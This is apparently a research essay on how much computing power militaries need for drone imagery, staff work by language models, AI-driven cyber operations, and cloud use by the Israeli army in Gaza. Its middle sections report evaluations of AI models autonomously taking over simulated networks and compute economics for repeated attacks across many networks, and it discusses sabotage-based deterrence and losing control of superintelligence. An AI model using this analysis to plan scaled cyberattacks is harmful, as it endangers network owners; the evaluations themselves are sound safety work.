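Weight and battery life do not matter in a data centre, so a force can run the largest detector on everything its cameras record. Suppose 1,000 drones film around the clock and the detector checks one image a second from each. Checking those 86 million images a day would take about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which nine H100s could handle. Checking all 30 images that each drone records every second would take about 260 H100s.

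Analysing satellite imagery is no more demanding. At half a metre per pixel, the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land would fill about 360 million square tiles, each 1,280 pixels across. Running the largest YOLOv7 on every tile once a day would take about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which 36 H100s could supply. Commercial satellites collect far less imagery than that at such high resolution. Running ten detectors for different kinds of target at 30 centimetres per pixel would take about 1,000 chips.

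Cameras and radio links are more likely than chips to limit this work. In 2020 the European Space Agency put a small model on a briefcase-sized satellite to recognise cloudy pictures, so that the satellite could discard them and use its limited bandwidth for useful ones. Miller and Lohn report that the model was right 96 per cent of the time.

The early history of Project Maven also suggests that chips were not the binding constraint. Lawfare reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected its first software because they found it useless. They later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong, and running the same software on faster chips would not have corrected them. Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, but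 many potential users remained reluctant to use it.

A general-purpose model that handles both text and images would need far more compute to examine the same images. It might turn each image into about 1,500 tokens. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it performs about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per image, some 360 times as many as the largest YOLOv7. Processing one image a second from each of the 1,000 drones would then take about 3,000 H100s, and processing every image would take about 90,000.

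A force can use far fewer chips by running the detector first and sending only the images it flags to the general model. If the detector flagged one image in 100, the general model would need about 30 chips. But the general model would never receive images in which the detector missed a target, such as an unfamiliar kind of launcher. Whether thousands more chips are justified depends on how often the detector misses targets.

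Searching an archive could temporarily use more compute. Suppose a new detector has to check five years of film from the 1,000 drones, again at one image a second. That is about 160 billion images, which 1,000 H100s would finish in 16 days. Ten times as many chips would take about a day and a half. That would be a large gain if the archive shows where a missile battery is hiding this week.

### Staff work by language models

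Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that agentic workflows used 894 million tokens a day in the Iran war, DefenseScoop reported. In these workflows, AI agents do jobs such as searching reports, comparing them and drafting a summary.

The number of chips needed for that figure depends on the size of the model, and for many large models, on the "active" parameters, the subset used for each token. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude in the war, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. With an assumed 100 billion active parameters and two floating-point operations per parameter, each token takes 200 billion operations. A day's 894 million tokens then take about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 2.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second, which about 21 H100s could supply.

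Load in busy hours exceeds the daily average. Handling ten times the average load would take about 210 H100s, or 2,100 for a model with a trillion active parameters.

A second official figure is about 22 times Stanley's. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, Maven's usage reached approximately 20 billion tokens on its busiest day. The article wrongly describes tokens as individual mathematical operations, but a phone can do 20 billion of those in a fraction of a second, so the spokesperson must have meant tokens. On the same assumptions, that day's work would have taken about 470 H100s. If busy hours ran at ten times the day's average, they would have needed 4,700, and a model ten times larger would raise that to 47,000.

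The two figures probably count different things. If both covered the same usage, a daily average of 894 million tokens over the 38-day air war would give a total of 34 billion, and the 20 billion used on the busiest day would be more than half of it. The spokesperson also said that peak daily usage had risen by 4,425 per cent, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million. The 20 billion could include tokens from outside agentic workflows or from one exceptional job. Planning with the larger number is safer because a force needs enough chips for its busiest day.

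Figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide a check on the method. In early 2025 it published data for one day of its service, when an average of about 1,800 H800 chips handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. It reused stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens, so each chip computed about 240 million tokens on average. DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters. At the same efficiency, a model with 100 billion would need about ten chips to handle the Pentagon's 894 million tokens and about 230 to handle the 20 billion.

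The estimate of 21 chips is roughly twice what an efficient company would need. That margin is reasonable because DeepSeek had enough customers to group their requests and keep its chips busy, which would be harder for a classified service with fewer users.

A model needs enough chips to hold it in memory even when nobody is using it. A model with 100 billion active parameters might have a trillion in total. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips, and a field server with ten could not hold it. Secret networks are not connected to public ones, and each network needs its own copy, so a command with five separate networks would need at least 65 H100s.

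### What the token figures leave out

The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text. With 100,000 tokens already in memory, a model with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, performs about 400 billion extra operations for each new token, which roughly triples the total. Developers have found ways to reduce this work, but agents that keep long records of what they have done could still need several times as many chips as the rule suggests.

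Neither official said whether the tokens were input or output, or whether the count included stored results that the system reused. If most of the 20 billion were reused input, the computing load was much smaller than for 20 billion new tokens.

The token counts also omit most work on imagery, because detectors do not read or write tokens. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon's AI office ran Maven's text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its computer-vision models. A March 2026 memo ordered the transfer of all oversight of the system to the AI office, but token counts would miss the detectors' work under either arrangement. The estimates for 1,000 drones suggest that imagery work adds tens or hundreds of chips, unless the Pentagon uses general-purpose models to analyze its video.

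GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it and sent tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 50 million prompts in the first five months, at 2,000 tokens each, the platform would have used about 670 million tokens a day, which would take about 16 H100s to process.

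A small amount of compute could still be valuable. An official told the *Examiner* that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine to twelve months. Even if the staff had used a billion tokens, 23 H100s could have processed them in one day. The official did not say whether the faster orders were as good as the usual ones.

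GenAI.mil has grown since then. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Graham reported in September that more than two million people had used the portal in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If two million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, enough for a long document and a few questions, they would use as many tokens every day as Maven did on its busiest day.

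The Pentagon has also extended Maven to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Iran war had shown that planners needed to compare operations with a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. That comparison might take many tokens, but a shortage of missiles would still limit the resulting plans.

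None of these estimates covers cyber operations, where the opponent's compute also affects how much a force needs.

### What the bottleneck could be

On these figures, Stanley's bottleneck cannot be a national shortage of chips. The 470 H100s needed for Maven's busiest day equal 0.03 per cent of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre alone, and even the 47,000 in the highest estimate equal only about 3 per cent.

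A shortage of chips on the network where they are needed could still be severe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report based on unnamed officials, describes such a shortage at American intelligence agencies. They run their classified models mainly on separate Amazon data centres, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for that work. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require far more electricity and liquid cooling than the older buildings could provide, so the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not test or use those versions on their classified networks. A White House spokesman dismissed leaks of this kind as selective and unverified, but did not say that the agencies had enough chips.

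Idle older chips would not have helped in that situation, because the model the agencies wanted would not run on them. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently, and the White House let the NSA keep using it to get around the shortage. New chips alone would not have given the NSA access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. The agencies could have moved some work to unclassified networks, but that would have risked exposing secrets.

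The White House approved a request for $9 billion to fix the shortage and redirected another $800 million for faster purchases. The $9 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the cost per chip assumed for the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's planned data centres. That is nearly 400 times what Maven's busiest day required. The agencies may be paying mainly for secure buildings, may expect demand to grow very quickly, or may already process far more text than the Pentagon's figures show. Reading a billion intercepted messages a day, at 200 tokens each, would take about 4,700 H100s. Intercepts alone would therefore not explain the request unless the agencies used much larger models or processed each message for longer.

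Plans for the AI Arsenal fit the view that location is a large part of the problem. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) described three sizes of site to Congress: national centres of over 100 megawatts, regional ones of over 10, and portable units of up to one. A one-megawatt portable unit could run nearly 1,000 H100s, at about a kilowatt each. That could handle Maven's busiest day if the work came in evenly and the right model and data were on site. A 10-megawatt centre could handle the same day even if work came in at ten times the average rate during busy hours. The national centres would mostly do other work, since Stanley wants them to train the largest models on classified data.

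His testimony also shows why officials might worry about a chip shortage before one occurs. During the war the number of users rose fourfold and daily AI data consumption rose eightfold. If consumption rose eightfold again in each of the next two wars, the number of chips would rise from 470 to about 30,000. The Pentagon would have to start building secure data centres before it had proof that it needed them.

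### An agent for every soldier or drone

Stanley wants to extend the Pentagon's AI to more than three million users. The compute required depends mainly on whether people ask a model for occasional help or keep agents running all day. A civilian power user, such as someone who writes code with AI, uses up to 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second around the clock processes 4.3 million a day.

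| Use | Tokens a day | H100s, 100 billion active parameters | H100s, 1 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic workflows in the Iran war | 894 million | 21 | 210 |
| Maven's busiest day | 20 billion | 470 | 4,700 |
| Three million power users | 750 billion | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| Three million continuous agents | 13 trillion | 300,000 | 3 million |

With the smaller model, one H100 could run about ten continuous agents, and an agent for everybody would take a fifth of Colossus 2. With the larger model, an agent for everybody would take two data centres like Colossus 2, which together would hold a tenth of the world's stock of AI chips and use more than 3 gigawatts of electricity. Ten agents per person on the larger model would take the entire world stock. The AI Arsenal, at roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, could run an agent for everybody on the smaller model but for only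 one person in five on the larger.

Existing compute is easily enough for the wartime use that the Pentagon has disclosed, but it would not be enough if armies found work for millions of large agents. The Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil by May 2026, according to Stanley. If all of them ran continuously on the smaller model, they would need about 6,000 H100s. But he described them as tools that look up laws and answer questions, and such agents run only when someone uses them.

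Drones need much less data-centre compute than soldiers might. If Ukraine's 9,000 daily drones each fly for half an hour, about 190 are in the air at any moment. Running a continuous text agent for each would take about 19 H100s with the smaller model. Also processing one image per second from each drone would raise the total to about 570.

A fleet of 100,000 drones in the air at once would need about 300,000 H100s for the same service, plus 100,000 video links that an enemy would be trying to jam. Modules on the drones remove the need for both. Small Wars Journal's account of the Pacific points to a harder, intermediate case, in which drones split work between their own chips and a distant server. Each drone then needs enough onboard compute to finish the job when the link fails, so the server saves little hardware.

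### Figures that would settle the question

The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, for each network, the number and type of chips available, how busy they are, and how long jobs wait. Compute is scarce on a secret network if its chips are nearly always busy while urgent jobs wait for hours, but not if the chips are idle most of the time while people wait for accounts or security approvals. Token counts can't show which is happening, because the same 20 billion tokens could use all of one system's capacity and very little of another's.

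It would also have to separate input, output and reused tokens, and give at least the rough size of the models. DeepSeek published most of this for its commercial service despite having many competitors. A military has better reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could learn which sites to attack. But monthly totals released a year late would reveal little about targets.

The value of the jobs that finished late or never ran would be the hardest figure to obtain. A one-hour delay in finding a mobile missile launcher might limit a war effort, but a queue of 10,000 requests to shorten emails does not. Commanders could measure the effect of delays during an exercise by giving one of two similar headquarters more chips than usual and comparing how many useful decisions each reached in time.

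## Whether more compute keeps adding advantage

An exercise of that kind might find that the extra chips made no difference, because some military tasks have a performance ceiling that more compute cannot raise. A drone, for example, needs to recognise its target only once. If a detector already finds 95 of the 100 vehicles in a set of images, more chips can help it find at most five more.

Other tasks are contests, in which the result depends on how much each side puts in. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for them in 1980: if one side spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Suppose two countries search the same program for flaws, one to exploit them and the other to repair them, and the defender has seven times as much compute. By Tullock's formula, the attacker is the first to find one flaw in eight. If the attacker doubles its compute, its share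 rises to two in nine. If the defender then doubles too, the attacker's share falls back to one in eight, with both countries using twice as much compute as before.

When an opponent keeps changing a task, extra compute can remain useful where it would otherwise stop helping. Accuracy at recognising tanks reaches a ceiling if tanks always look the same, but an enemy who designs new decoys every week forces the other side to retrain its detector every week. Physical limits slow both sides, since somebody has to build the decoys and photograph them. Cyber operations have few such limits, so they are the best place to look for continuing returns to compute.

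### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

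A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview and from about 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

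Models did much better with larger token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also tested models on shorter tasks, each requiring a single skill. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that to roughly 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

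These returns continue, but each further gain takes more compute. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from one million to two million. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

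*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models examined on the short tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation, the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, short of completing every step on average, although AISI had found the earlier version still improving at that limit. A model close to finishing the simulation has little left to gain there, even if more compute would help against a harder network.

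Any state can afford enough compute for a single attack of the kind tested. On the short tasks, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, may cost more. Under the assumptions used in the estimates for staff work, including 100 billion active parameters, one H100 would need a little over two days for a 100-million-token run. A thousand H100s could run about 430 attempts a day.

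### Repeating the attack

Suppose each attempt on a network has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 per cent, so at least one succeeds 83 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 97 per cent. The tenth attempt adds only about one percentage point, compared with 30 for the first.

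The attacker gets more from the same compute by spreading it over many networks. Of a thousand attempts on one network, those after the first ten would add almost nothing. Ten attempts on each of 100 networks would capture about 97 of them, and one attempt on each of 1,000 would capture about 300. As long as there are more networks of the same kind, the number captured grows in proportion to compute. At $85 an attempt, a thousand attempts would cost $85,000.

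The value of breaking into more networks depends on what the attacker wants. A state trying to disrupt an enemy's economy, or to collect intelligence wherever it can, benefits from every additional network, but one that needs to disable a particular air-defence network before a raid gains nothing from breaking into 300 small firms.

Treating repeated runs as independent tends to overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Twenty-five short runs use as many tokens as one long run. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, more than double the long run's rate. But the 5 per cent is an average over many tasks. The model could always solve one task in 20 and never solve the other 19 in so short a run, in which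 case 25 short runs would still solve only one in 20.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on tasks outside cyber operations by splitting a fixed number of tokens into ten separate attempts. The share of software repairs that succeeded rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, and some of the newest models did worse at mathematics when they had to start over. Splitting 100 million tokens the same way on The Last Ones would leave 10 million for each attempt, and no model has finished the task with that few.

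### Networks that fight back

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they were small and had no active defenders or defensive software. The model also started with access already granted and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and in May it was working on tests that included active defences. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because the simpler settings have become too easy for AI.

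Repeated attempts would help an attacker less if failures could alert the defender. Suppose half of all failed attempts alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out permanently. The table compares this case with independent attempts.

| Attempts | 30% chance each, independent | 60% chance each, independent | 30% chance each, half of failures end the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
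| 2 | 51% | 84% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99% | 46% |

An attacker facing such a defender never gets much above 46 per cent, no matter how many chips it has. To do better, it needs a model that fails less often or is harder to detect, and developing one may take a lot of compute.

Long attacks are also sensitive to small improvements in defence. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes tests of leading models on 1,148 simulated networks. The models did much better at the early stages of a break-in than at moving from one machine to the next. If an attack has 32 equally hard steps, the attacker needs a success rate of about 96 per cent at each step to have a 30 per cent chance of finishing. A defender who lowers that rate to 90 per cent cuts the chance of finishing to about 3 per cent. The attacker would then need about 100 independent attempts, instead of ten, for a 97 per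 cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Defenders can also use AI, and they have an advantage because one repair protects everyone who installs it. A software company that finds a flaw first can protect thousands of networks from attackers who would exploit it. But organisations that don't install the repair remain open to attack, however much compute the software company has.

### How long a lead lasts

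A lead in hacking is worth most before others can download an equally good model. AISI's July 2026 estimate of that delay, four to seven months, comes from tests of two leading open-weight models. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had not been the best model of its time. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time.

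The open-weight models cost less to run than Opus. A 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so about 70 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and running more copies of a model that always stalls at the same step would not take over a network. Cheap compute for running a model therefore cannot fully replace the compute used to train a better one.

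For a task with a ceiling, a delay of four to seven months hardly matters in a long rivalry, because the trailing side soon has a good enough model. In a contest, the leader can use those months to attack or, as Patel argued, to repair its own software. AISI warned that its figures do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and CAISI later found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, which suggests that matching those jumps may take longer.

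### From chips to workers

A stronger claim is that compute will turn into labour of every kind. IAPS expects that it may become directly convertible into many forms of mental work over the coming decade or decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls AI chips the currency of economic power, because a large group of capable agents could rival a skilled workforce. A nation's power would then depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on. Limits on how much compute helps with any one task would matter less, since a country could move spare agents from searching images to designing weapons.

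The nearest published estimate of how much work today's chips could do is measured in text rather than workers. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), estimates that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. It says that if these GPUs ran the best reasoning models, they could produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written.

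The American chips could produce about 52 trillion tokens a day, four times the text of the roughly 130 million different books Google counted in 2010, assuming 100,000 tokens per book. Finishing The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens, and AISI estimates that the same work would take a person 20 hours, which comes to at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At 1.5 million tokens an hour, the chips could do roughly 35 million hours of work a day, as much as 4.3 million people working eight hours each.

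Longer jobs take more tokens for each hour of human work. AISI estimates that a week's work takes billions of tokens. At one billion tokens per 40-hour week, the same chips would replace only about 260,000 people. Both headcounts could be several times too low, because AISI's token counts include text that the agents read, which takes less computing than text they write. They could also be far too high, because they assume that agents can do the work and that the chips are used for nothing else.

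Even an accurate count of AI workers would not be enough to predict how much output they add. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, equivalent to a million human researchers. In the cautious version of their example, AI research speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Such a large gap between the increase in labor and the increase in speed is plausible because experiments take time and some work cannot start until other work is finished.

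Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They think either that today's models are not yet capable enough for that much output to change the foundations of national power, or that nobody has found the right way to use it. The admission is notable because it comes from a company whose business depends on selling AI.

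### Work that nobody can check

More compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. For example, an agent that sees its program fail can try something else. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget for a set of hard mathematics problems from one million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the score. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, though this may be partly due to how the test is graded.

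Giving each model ten separate attempts at the medical questions, from the same total budget, raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50 to 78 per cent. But a doctor using the model would still have to work out which answers were good. A commander with ten war plans would have the same problem, because a plan can be fully tested only in war. Extra compute may therefore help less with strategy than with hacking.

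Planning is nevertheless a contest, and Pruet and colleagues describe how a small lead in it could have a large effect. They measure planning by depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably foresee. Some moves look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. For example, an army might move its fuel forward to speed up deliveries, then discover that it can supply the new depot by only one road. A side that can see one decision further than its opponent can set traps of this kind that the opponent cannot avoid.

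If a planner has ten options at each decision and examines them all, looking one decision further ahead takes ten times as much compute. The sevenfold American lead over China would then be too small to add even one decision. Better methods ignore most of the options and so can look further with the same compute, but the benefit of more compute would still come in jumps. An advantage might bring nothing for years and then a great deal once the planner could look far enough ahead to see a common trap.

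### Whether rivals would sabotage each other

If more compute always brought more power, a country with less compute would have a reason to destroy its rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this possibility. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

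The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state about to build it would endanger every other state, because it could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and by bombing the data centres if nothing else worked. Each government would expect this and so hold back from a race to superintelligence.

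Much of the argument rests on how hard it is to protect a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and a rival could interfere during construction or threaten something else the state values. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that would spare ordinary commercial services. If they are right, politics limits the advantage from compute, because beyond some point a larger project mainly makes its owner a target.

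Critics object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, based on a guess about a rival's progress. If the guess is wrong, sabotage may start a conflict over an AI system that wasn't dangerous. If it comes too late, the rival may already have copied the finished model to other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary technical fault, which lowers the risk of escalation. But it doesn't warn a government that blames its own engineers for the failure. Sabotage could still prevent the project from finishing, though it would then have to succeed every time.

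In Pruet and colleagues' analysis of two countries, one permanently behind the other, the weaker country's incentive to attack depends on how AI improves. If AI improves gradually as compute grows, the weaker country can tolerate being behind and would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, waiting may be riskier than attacking. AISI's results for groups of tasks look gradual, since each doubling of tokens improves performance by about the same amount. Performance on a single task can still change abruptly, as it did on The Last Ones at about 30 million tokens. The theory of sabotage depends on a similar jump in a country's overall power, which no test has measured.

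### What would show the returns continuing

AISI's published curves show how an attacker performs with different amounts of compute against a network with no active defence. Testers would have to vary the compute on both sides to distinguish a ceiling, where more compute no longer helps the attacker, from a contest, where the defender's compute can offset the attacker's. Suppose an attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time when both sides have a standard amount of compute. If ten times the compute raises its success rate to 60 per cent, and giving the defender ten times as much brings it back to 30, relative compute matters. If the rate stays at 30 per cent however much compute the attacker uses, the attacker has reached a ceiling. The rate could also fall towards zero as both sides' compute increases together. Compute would then favour defence, and even a country with less of it than its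 rival could become safer as both acquired more.

Evidence about AI workers would have to come from measuring what they produce. Researchers could give similar laboratories different amounts of compute and count the discoveries that others confirm. If ten times the compute produced only slightly more confirmed discoveries, the returns to compute would be levelling off, even while the number of agents kept growing.

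Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of supply that would help interpret such results. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use the country's chips for a national purpose until that capacity is running. With a latency of three months, the capacity would arrive too late for a war lasting a few weeks.

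## What ran short in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

When the Israeli army's own servers could not keep up in October 2023, it added computing capacity within weeks because it could rent from American companies that already had data centres in Israel. Ukraine can rent plenty of capacity too, but its soldiers reach it over links that Russia tries to jam. After the 2026 air campaign against Iran, in which American forces struck hundreds of targets a day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called compute a bottleneck.

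### Israel's overloaded servers

The Israeli army runs what it calls an operational cloud on its own servers. Soldiers use it to mark targets, watch live drone footage and direct fire. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, the army gave so many more people access that the system overloaded and threatened to slow operations, according to Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that provides the army's computing. She told a conference in July 2024 that her unit switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but still needed more capacity and turned to commercial cloud companies.

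+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, obtained a recording of the talk. Its investigation, which Responsible Statecraft reprinted as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, also quotes a security source on an intelligence system behind many of the air strikes: "There were 30 times more users, so it just crashed." Dembinsky was praising cloud companies at an industry event, but she was also admitting that her own unit's systems had failed, and the source's account supports hers. Of the three wars, Gaza is the clearest case of an army running out of computing capacity.

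The shortage was not mainly of AI chips. Opening a map, a video feed or a list of targets takes ordinary processors, storage and network capacity. Thousands of new users can exhaust these even if none of them runs a neural network.

The Israeli army's use of AI grew quickly from a small base. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, which drew on leaked Israeli and Microsoft records, reported that the army's monthly consumption of AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rose sevenfold in October 2023 and was 64 times the pre-war level by March 2024. Translation made up about half of this consumption over the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), put the March figure at nearly 200 times the level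 before the 7 October attack. One investigation used a baseline of a month and the other about a week, which may explain much of the gap.

Storage and general server use grew far less. Mednick and colleagues found that the army's use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war, and that the data it kept on them doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024. +972 Magazine found that average monthly storage use was 60 per cent higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it. TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025) reports an increase of more than 155 per cent between June 2023 and April 2024. These figures cover only Microsoft. The army also bought from Google and Amazon and ran its own machines, so its total compute use could have grown faster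 or more slowly.

The timing suggests that the army had reasons besides overloaded servers for turning to commercial AI. The ground invasion began in the last days of October, so most of that month's sevenfold rise probably came before it. Dembinsky said that the companies' AI was the most important thing they offered, ahead of the extra servers.

The army could get this capacity quickly because Israel had prepared for it. In 2021 the government signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, and the two companies opened data centres in the country in 2022 and 2023. A security source told +972 Magazine that the army could buy a thousand more servers for a million dollars at the press of a button. A contractor who helped army units move to the cloud said the units used to wait months or years for new services on the army's own machines.

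The army also needed people who knew the new systems. +972 Magazine reports that the Defence Ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. That is about $526 an hour, and the hours equal the work of roughly a dozen full-time engineers. The rented servers might have been much less useful without this small group.

### Calls, transcripts and listeners

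Rented capacity let the Israeli army store recordings of calls from much of the Palestinian population, whereas it used to delete old material to make room for new. According to a Guardian report carried as the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, officers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described the ambition as "a million calls an hour". As much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings ended up in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. If a two-minute call takes up about a megabyte, that is eight billion calls, or nearly a year's worth at a million an hour.

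Transcribing all the calls would take few chips. A million two-minute calls an hour contain about 33,000 hours of speech. If one H100 transcribes speech 100 times as fast as people talk, about 330 of them could keep up. About 33,000 people would have to be listening at any moment to hear the same calls.

More chips could therefore produce far more transcripts than Arabic speakers could check. The Israeli army told Mednick and colleagues that AI produced targets faster without making them less accurate, and that its analysts examined each target independently. The army says somebody who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations into Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can insert words that nobody spoke. An officer can catch such an error by listening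 to the original recording, but this takes time.

None of this shows how much the rented compute added to Israel's military results. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army made "negligible" operational use of the intelligence stored with Amazon compared with what it kept on its own systems, although officers sometimes consulted the Amazon data before air strikes. In one case they used it to find out who was in a building full of refugees where they believed a Hamas commander was hiding. They called off the strike because they did not know where in the building he was and feared that more harm to civilians would damage Israel's image.

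### Microsoft withdraws

Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The Guardian published its findings about the stored calls that August. In late September Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, including cloud storage and AI tools, according to Calcalist.

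By then the unit had apparently moved its recordings out of the Netherlands. Sources told the Guardian that the unit did so within days of publication and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Moving 8,000 terabytes in ten days takes a steady 74 gigabits a second, which is feasible between large data centres. GeekWeek's *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków* reported in May 2026 that the army was still using Google and Amazon without hindrance.

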